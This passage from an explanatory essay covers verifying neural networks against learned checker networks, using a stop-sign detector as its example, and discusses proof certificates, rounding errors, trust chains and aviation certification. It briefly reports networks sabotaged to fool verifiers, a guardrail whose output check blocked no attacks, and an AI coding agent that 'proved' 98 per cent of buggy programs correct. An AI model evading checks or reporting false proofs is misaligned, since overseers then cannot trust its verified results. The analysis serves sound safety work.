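None of these studies tested image detectors, so a developer would have to measure how often f and g fail on the same pictures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that g overlooks at most 5 per cent of f's failures, the developer needs about 60 labelled failures, and g must catch them all. If f fails on 1 per cent of stop-sign pictures, finding 60 failures takes about 6,000 labelled pictures. If f and g never fail together on those 6,000 pictures, the rule of three limits their joint failure rate to 0.05 per cent, which equals 1 per cent times 5 per cent, without assuming independence. Measuring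 independence therefore takes as many labels as measuring the joint failures directly. Neither is feasible at extremely low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence there. They also don't consider the subjective arguments for independence strong enough to replace experiments.

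### From the system's own neurons to another sensor

Some specifications are not independent of the system being verified. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, build theirs from the neurons of the network they want to verify. For each handwritten digit, they record which neurons are on, and which are off, for nearly all the training pictures of that digit. The specification requires the network to classify every picture that produces this pattern as that digit. These patterns covered up to 84 per cent of the test pictures, whereas small regions around the training pictures covered none.

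The neural specification greatly increases the number of realistic pictures that a proof covers, but it doesn't independently check f, the network being verified. Apart from the labels on the training pictures, everything in the specification comes from f. If f mistakes a 7 for a 1, the 7 may well produce the pattern for 1, in which case a successful proof guarantees that f classifies it as a 1. At one setting, 7,815 of the 10,000 test pictures matched the pattern for their own digit, and 24 matches were with the pattern for a different digit.

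Two networks trained separately on the same data, like the decoder and the distance estimator of Serrano and colleagues, are somewhat more independent, because separate training runs may produce different accidental errors. Training on different data also removes errors that come from one collection of photographs. A different architecture may remove others, though Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer Go program had the same weakness as the convolutional version. Neither different data nor a different architecture makes a snow-covered sign easier to see in a camera picture.

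Using a different source of information can help more than separate training. Suppose g looks up the car's position on a map of stop signs. Snow can hide a sign from the camera without affecting the map. If workers put up a sign yesterday, the camera can see it even though the map doesn't include it. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, f and g now have separate difficulty functions, and the covariance between them replaces the variance. If the pictures that are hard for the camera are unrelated to the gaps in the map, the covariance is zero and the failure rates can be multiplied to get the rate of joint failure. The covariance can also be negative, which would make joint failures rarer than under independence.

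A checker that uses information other than the picture is harder to include in a proof. The solver's query normally requires f and g to receive the same picture. If g reads a map instead, the solver can pair a picture of an empty road with a map entry that shows a stop sign and return them as a counterexample. To exclude such pairs, the developer would need a formula for which pictures can occur at which places on the map, and that formula would have to describe what a stop sign looks like. Agreement tests and vetoes don't have this problem, because the picture and the map entry come from the same real place. The checkers with the most independent errors are therefore better suited to tests and vetoes than to proofs.

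### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case in which two probabilities can be multiplied even though some inputs are harder than others. The case comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might be able to claim it has no design faults.

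Littlewood and Rushby don't use the secondary system's failure rate. They use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would eventually make it fail. Their argument, which leaves aside hardware breakdowns, has four steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The secondary system can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of a joint failure is at most the chance that the primary fails and the secondary is imperfect.
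3. Whether the secondary is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If the primary fails, the demand is probably a hard one, but a hard demand can't create a fault in the secondary.
4. The chance of a joint failure is therefore at most the primary's failure rate times the probability that the secondary is imperfect.

If one system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the other has, say, a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, both fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. Nobody knows either number exactly, and an assessor who doubts one system may have related doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby treat that uncertainty separately and show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can calculate a cautious limit from only three estimates.

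A trained stop-sign detector hardly qualifies as possibly perfect. The evidence Littlewood and Rushby have in mind includes a formal specification that experts trust and a proof that the software meets it, and "stop sign" has no such specification. If g misses 5 per cent of signs, its probability of imperfection is 1, and the limit is f's own failure rate. Even a detector that has passed every test is unlikely to be perfect, because it would have to recognise every sign it ever encounters.

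If a checker did have a credible claim to perfection, a proof would be much more valuable than an agreement test. If g were perfect, a verified f would be perfect on the proved domain too, so f would be at least as likely to be perfect there as g. An agreement test can't establish this, because f could still fail on pictures outside the test. But the proof would also rule out multiplying f's failure rate by the probability that g is imperfect. Any failure of f on the proved domain would show that g was imperfect, so the two are not independent.

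### Withholding the checker from the developers

Networks that make mostly different errors can lose that diversity later. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Retraining f on g's counterexamples reduces diversity more directly, because it removes only the failures that g catches.

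Suppose f fails on 20 kinds of picture, such as signs behind branches or signs against a low sun, and g has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each kind completely. If the developers have never used g, f passes the agreement proof only if g misses all 20 kinds, and the probability of that is about 10⁻²⁶. A pass would therefore be strong evidence that f has few kinds of failure or none. If the developers instead retrain f until it passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one kind of failure remains. The proof looks the same in both cases, so anyone relying on it needs to know how f was developed.

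A regulator could protect the value of the proof by keeping g secret until f is finished, as examiners do with exam questions. If f failed, the regulator could reveal only the result, or reveal the counterexamples and use a different checker next time. However, outsiders can't inspect or test a secret checker.

A bigger problem is that an f never trained against g will hardly ever pass a proof, because a single disagreement makes the proof fail, even if it occurs on an image of pure static. Without such training, Xie and colleagues obtained only the fifty proofs that are probably vacuous.

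A withheld checker is therefore more useful in an agreement test on real pictures. The manufacturer could verify f against its own checker, and the regulator could then test f against another that the manufacturer has never had. Suppose again that, in 1 per cent of stop-sign pictures, each network has an even chance of missing the sign. After the manufacturer's proof, f still fails on 0.25 per cent of the pictures, all of which its own checker also misses. The regulator's checker recognises the sign in half of these, so a test on 10,000 stop-sign pictures should find 12 or 13 violations. The chance of finding none is about four in a million. But if snow covers a sign so thoroughly that every network misses it, the regulator's test won't reveal the failure. Finding it requires a label from somebody who knows that the sign is there.

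## Where the chain of trust ends

A regulator's second checker can expose errors that the manufacturer's checker shares with the system, but it is also a network that needs testing. Engineers have methods for closing most of the gaps between an agreement proof and a real car. It is harder to establish that the checker's "yes" corresponds to an actual stop sign, because no proof covers that step.

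### The trusted base of an agreement proof

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to be true of the real system. For an agreement proof, it has four parts.

| Part | Example of a failure | What can close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tool | A bug makes the solver report "proved" although a violation exists | A proof that a small program re-checks |
| Deployed network | The car's chip rounds numbers that the solver treated as exact | A proof about the chip's own arithmetic |
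| Input domain | The camera records a picture outside the domain | A test in the car that detects such pictures |
| Meaning of the checker | g outputs "no" for a faded stop sign | Evidence about real signs |

The domain is the simplest of these. If the proof covers every possible combination of pixel values, no picture can fall outside it. If the domain is narrower, the car has to detect pictures that the proof doesn't cover. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a classification of methods for checking AI output, gives the useful rule that the domain must be a condition that people state in advance and a computer can test on the input. "Every pixel is within 0.05 of this photograph" meets the rule, but "ordinary daytime driving" doesn't. The autoencoder condition of Xie and colleagues also meets it, because the car can run the autoencoder and compare the two pictures. Such a test closes the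 gap only by detecting when the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Proofs that a small program can re-check

Solvers for neural networks are large, heavily optimised programs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the algorithms are sound in theory but that bugs in the code sometimes undermine them. Proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to write machine-checked proofs, routinely deal with this problem by separating search from checking. Any program, however unreliable, may search for a proof, but the assistant accepts only steps that a small core program, the kernel, has confirmed, so users have to trust the kernel but not the search program.

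The same idea works for networks. If a property fails, a counterexample is enough to prove it. If the property holds, the tool has to output a proof, which *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes as a tree. Each branch fixes a neuron as on or off, and each leaf is a combination the solver found impossible. The leaf contains a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

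The toy networks from earlier have a proof with three leaves. In one of them, both neurons are on and the solver has to rule out three constraints holding together:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 (the checker outputs "yes")
- 2x₁ + x₂ < 2 (the system doesn't brake)
- x₂ ≤ 1 (the input is in the domain)

The multipliers are 2, 1 and 1. Doubling the first constraint gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3, and adding the other two gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ < 3, so no input satisfies all three. For the retrained system that sometimes failed to brake, the second constraint was 2x₁ + x₂ < 2.2. The same multipliers then give 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ < 3.2, which don't contradict each other, so a program re-checking the proof would reject it.

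This program, the proof checker, is separate from the checker g. It only confirms that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for numbers of a given size, the time to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients in the constraints. The arithmetic uses exact fractions, so rounding can't cause a mistake.

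Marabou, the tool that Xie and colleagues adapted, can output such proofs. When *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced the feature, a simple, separate checker confirmed all but 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A failed leaf means the proof is incomplete, though the property may still be true. Without the checker, users would have seen only Marabou's report of "proved".

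Several gaps remain. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, so users have to trust the simplification. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the tool's features. The number of leaves in a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so proofs can become very large. Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network, then proving that the result carries over to the original, but they haven't yet evaluated the method. Other tools would need different proof checkers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of evidence that verification tools construct, including one that divides the input region into pieces and gives a bound for each.

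Users also have to trust the proof checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes one whose core was verified in the theorem prover Imandra. A pen-and-paper argument connects Marabou's proofs to the format this core accepts. The chain of trust for the verification tool therefore ends at Imandra and a few pages of mathematics. This is a reasonable place to stop, because anyone with the training can check the mathematics for mistakes.

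Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, the command "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the kernel accepts the result (Koomullil, 2026, *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, a company preprint). Koomullil's system therefore also lists every assumption behind a proof and permits only three standard axioms.

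The system calculates how far a product falls under a patent claim from a learned model's similarity scores. Koomullil compares it to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures the user types in. Similarly, an agreement proof guarantees agreement with g, but not that g is correct.

### The network in the proof and the network in the car

Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1. The same sum gives 1 when rearranged as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. A network adds thousands of terms, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders.

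Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can cause a proved property to fail when the network runs. They used a verification tool meant to either prove a property or find a counterexample. For some pictures, the tool reported that no change within a small limit could alter the network's answer. They then found changed pictures within that limit that the running network classified differently, using several standard implementations on both ordinary processors and graphics chips.

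Even a solver with perfect arithmetic would prove a property only of the idealised network, while the car runs a rounded version whose output can vary from one run to the next, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the calculation, and every verification tool they tested gave wrong results on them. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they don't show how often a proof would fail for an honestly trained network.

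Even a network that nobody has tampered with can be close to failing. In the toy proof, the system's output at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 is exactly 1, the threshold for braking. If the weights were less simple than 2 and 1, rounding might make a chip calculate 0.9999999 for such an input, and the car wouldn't brake. A developer could prove that the output exceeds the threshold by some margin, but would also need a proof that the rounding error is smaller than that margin. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the deployed arithmetic accurately or conservatively, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

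Rounding affects g differently. Because g doesn't have to run in the car, its exact mathematical version can serve as the specification. But g's test record comes from running a rounded version on labelled photographs. For that record to apply to the exact version, a tester should count a sign as recognised only if g's score exceeds the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error.

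A bad translation can also make the object in a proof differ from the real one. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had an AI coding agent translate 206 short Python programs into Dafny, a language with an established verifier, and try to prove them correct. Half of the programs contained a known bug. An agent that did the whole job in one stage "proved" 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the buggy ones. When Lahiri split the work into stages and hid the goal from the translation stage, 92 per cent of the system's verdicts were right, but it did not reach a verdict on every program, and only 57 per cent of the programs received a correct one.

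Turning a ReLU network into constraints is mechanical, so the risk is much smaller for f and g. Engineers still have to confirm that the car uses the same weights as the proof and that its software crops and resizes pictures as the proof assumes.

### Six places to stop

Exact arithmetic and small kernels can't show what a "yes" from g means. That takes other evidence, and the possible sources differ in whether they lie outside the chain of networks, whether anyone can measure their errors, and whether they cover every input in the proof.

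| End point | Evidence from outside | Measurable errors | Covers every input in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Yes | Yes, mostly | No |
| Physical measurement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-used algorithm | Partly | Partly | If it accepts them all |
| Record of operation | Yes | Only failures that people notice | No |
| Regulator's network | Only through its tests | With labels | Yes |
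| Further model | Only through its tests | With labels | Yes |

**Human labels.** Labels provide outside evidence as long as the annotators don't see g's answers first, and a second group of annotators can reveal many of the first group's mistakes. But the annotators look at the same pictures as g. If snow hides a sign completely, they may all record "no sign", so g's "no" counts as correct and its measured miss rate is too low. Adding more annotators wouldn't correct this error. For some properties, human judgement is itself the standard. If a reply has to be polite, for example, there may be no fact beyond the annotators' judgement for them to get wrong.

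Physical measurement can provide labels that don't depend on the camera. For example, a surveyor can walk along the road and find the snow-covered sign. Somebody still has to use the positions of the sign and the car to work out whether the sign was in front of the car and close enough to matter. Measurement is simpler when the property is a quantity. A tape measure could establish the car's true distance for Serrano and colleagues' lane-marker network far more precisely than the 0.25 metres their specification allowed. But nobody can survey the scene in every picture in the domain, and no instrument can measure whether a research report is logically consistent.

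*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* derives its rules from reference algorithms that have managed video streaming and internet traffic for years. Their long use is outside evidence that they work well overall, but not that each of their decisions is right. The algorithms don't always follow the rules derived from them. For video streaming, one satisfied the rules in all the test cases where they applied, and the other in 87 per cent. For internet traffic, there was only one rule, which the two algorithms satisfied in 81 and 79 per cent of cases. That rule is also weak, since it requires only that the sending rate change, up or down.

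None of the three video networks tested satisfied all 30 video rules. The largest provably satisfied one and broke 28, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining rule. The 28 violations aren't necessarily mistakes, because developers use networks to do better than the old algorithms, and the paper itself offers the rules as guidance. One violation does look like a mistake, because the network chose the highest picture quality just after a slow download, with only one piece of video in reserve. But anyone who knows that viewers dislike pauses can see that mistake without consulting the reference algorithm.

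For stop signs, the closest equivalent would be an older detector with hand-written rules about colour and shape. Engineers largely replaced such detectors with networks because the networks made fewer mistakes.

A record of years in operation provides outside evidence, but only about failures that somebody notices. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction may leave no trace. Suppose cars pass 300,000 stop signs and drivers report no failures. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that the rate of reported failures is at most one in 100,000. If drivers report only a tenth of the failures, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

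Better records don't fully solve this. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a preprint proposing a standard format for records of automated decisions, separates checking a record from checking the judgement behind it. An auditor can confirm that a car's log matches what its detector reported without knowing whether the detector was right. A checker used in a proof has no record of operation unless the manufacturer also runs it in cars.

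A regulator's network may have a better test record than the manufacturer's, but the evidence for it is still a test record. A regulator could also declare that, for the purposes of approval, a stop sign is whatever its network recognises as one, in which case the network couldn't be wrong about what the rule requires.

The kilogram is a precedent for treating a standard as correct by definition. From 1889 to 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the unit, so its mass was always exactly one kilogram, even though its mass and those of its copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms. The convention worked because people who weigh things mainly need to share a unit. But a pedestrian needs the car to stop at the actual sign, and declaring the regulator's network correct by definition doesn't make it any better at detecting that sign.

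Another model can check g, and it may work well without giving any guarantee. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework in which one language model screens another's inputs and outputs. Both models in the test came from the same family. The input check blocked both kinds of attack in all 30 runs of each, while the output check blocked neither. Only a comparison with known attacks revealed this difference.

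Measuring a model's errors also requires reliable reference answers. In a small trial by Kadaboina, the false-alarm rate for the same group of model reviewers differed by about 40 percentage points between collections of programming problems. Kadaboina suspects that flawed reference solutions were partly responsible, although the reviewers' instructions may instead have suited one collection better.

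No end point in the table has all three advantages, for a general reason. Anything that gives an answer for every picture in the domain is a formula, an algorithm or a network, and if people knew it was always right, they could put it in the specification in place of g. Evidence from the road covers only a finite number of pictures, so it can give only an upper limit on g's miss rate.

### Definitions and conventions as the only anchors

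Yin calls a chain of judges with no grounding "trust recursion". He argues that the chain can end at the kernel of a system whose questions a computer can always decide, at a definition, or at a conventional standard such as a unit of measurement. Another model of the same kind can't end it, because both models' errors come from the same source.

This describes the verification tool well, since its chain ends at a small kernel. The exclusion of sibling models also fits the evidence on shared errors among language models. But the claim is too narrow for stop signs, because a surveyor's note that a sign stands at a junction is an observation, not a definition or a convention. The claim also doesn't fit one of Yin's own examples, a system that monitors a model's behaviour. He says that system's chain ends at a baseline of earlier measurements of how the model normally responds.

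Elsewhere in the preprint, Yin accepts objective evidence such as measurements and known correct answers, and says no stronger evidence is available for questions about the open world. On that reading, the chain for g can end at observations, but observations show only that g was right in the cases somebody checked. The claim rests on Yin's own argument and classification in a single-author preprint. He acknowledges that independent human raters haven't tested the scheme yet, and that the scheme doesn't establish whether a formal property is the right one to prove.

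### Foundations, endless chains and mutual support

Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty for beliefs in general. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the reasons must stop somewhere, go on forever or support each other. Foundationalists defend the first possibility, infinitists the second and coherentists the third.

A foundation doesn't have to be certain, so labelled photographs can be a starting point for testing g even though annotators sometimes make mistakes.

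An endless chain is the least promising answer for networks. Suppose that engineers prove that f brakes whenever g₁ outputs "yes", that g₁ outputs "yes" whenever g₂ does, and so on. The limit that g's miss rate places on f then applies at every link. On the domain of the proofs:

failure rate of f ≤ miss rate of g₁ ≤ miss rate of g₂ ≤ …

Extending the chain therefore cannot tighten the limit on f, and no limit exists until somebody measures one of the networks against real signs. Philosophers who defend endless chains of reasons can reject this comparison, because a new reason can add support of its own, while a new network adds none until somebody tests it.

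Mutual support is more promising but can easily mislead. Yin had copies of a language model apply his classification without seeing his answers. The copies agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77 to 0.84) but much less with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). Either side could be wrong, but the copies' agreement shows only that they apply the instructions in the same way, as Yin acknowledges.

### Regnault's thermometers

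The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how much mutual checking can achieve without a trusted standard. Early experimenters marked the freezing and boiling points of water on their instruments and divided the space between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking that assumption requires measuring temperature, which requires an already trusted thermometer. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers disagreed between the two marks, and nobody could say which was right.

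In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the question of which fluid expands evenly. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because those made with different kinds of glass could agree at the fixed points but differ by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers did much better, giving nearly the same readings even when Regnault varied the density of the air inside. He therefore preferred air, but he didn't claim to have proved that it showed the true temperature.

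A comparability test can show that a type of instrument is bad without anyone knowing the right answer, and the same test works for stop-sign detectors. A developer could train ten detectors on different photographs and run them all on the same unlabelled frames. Whenever two disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagree often, this way of building detectors is unreliable.

Passing the test means less for detectors than it did for air thermometers. Regnault varied things he suspected of causing errors, such as the glass, so those errors showed up as disagreements between thermometers. Separately trained detectors can still make the same errors in snow or glare, and shared errors don't show up as disagreements. Gases also expand smoothly, so agreement at 200 and 250 degrees is good evidence about 225, but a tiny change to a picture can flip a detector's answer.

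Theory eventually supported thermometers as well. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat to define temperature without reference to any particular fluid, which let physicists calculate small corrections to gas thermometers. There is no comparable theory that specifies which pictures contain a stop sign.

Chang calls the more general lesson of this history epistemic iteration. People begin with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For example, people judged temperature by touch before they had thermometers, but they now trust a thermometer over their own hands.

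Learned checkers can contribute to such a process. In one of Yin's experiments, a simple rule flagged a language model's medical diagnosis as overconfident although a human reviewer had passed it, and Yin then judged the rule correct. A stop-sign detector could find mislabelled photographs in the same way. But someone has to re-examine each flagged case, because a team that changed every label to match the detector would get perfect agreement without learning whether the detector was right.

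### How aviation rules end the chain

Engineers who certify aircraft face a regress of tools checking tools, and they end it with an agreed procedure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to qualify a tool if they use it to skip or automate a required step and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five qualification levels. The strictest is for tools, such as a program that writes flight-control code, that could insert an error into the most critical software. A verification tool can at worst overlook an error, so it needs only one of the two lowest levels. At the lowest level, engineers mainly have to show that the tool does what they need in the setting where they will use it.

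A tool doesn't have to be qualified if its output is checked, so engineers could qualify a short program that re-checks every proof instead of qualifying the whole solver. The chain of trust ends because the authorities have decided how much evidence is enough for a given danger, even though somebody could always ask for more.

These rules don't establish what g means. As Yin notes, DO-178C grades software by the consequences of failure, not by where its specification comes from. In a neural specification, g is part of the requirement, and aviation practice expects people to review requirements and confirm that they describe what the aircraft should do. Nobody can do that by reading a file of weights. An applicant could instead present g as a verification tool, but its stated purpose would then be to detect stop signs, and the evidence that it does so would be its results on labelled pictures.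 An authority might reasonably accept a certain miss rate, but it would be relying on a test to do so.
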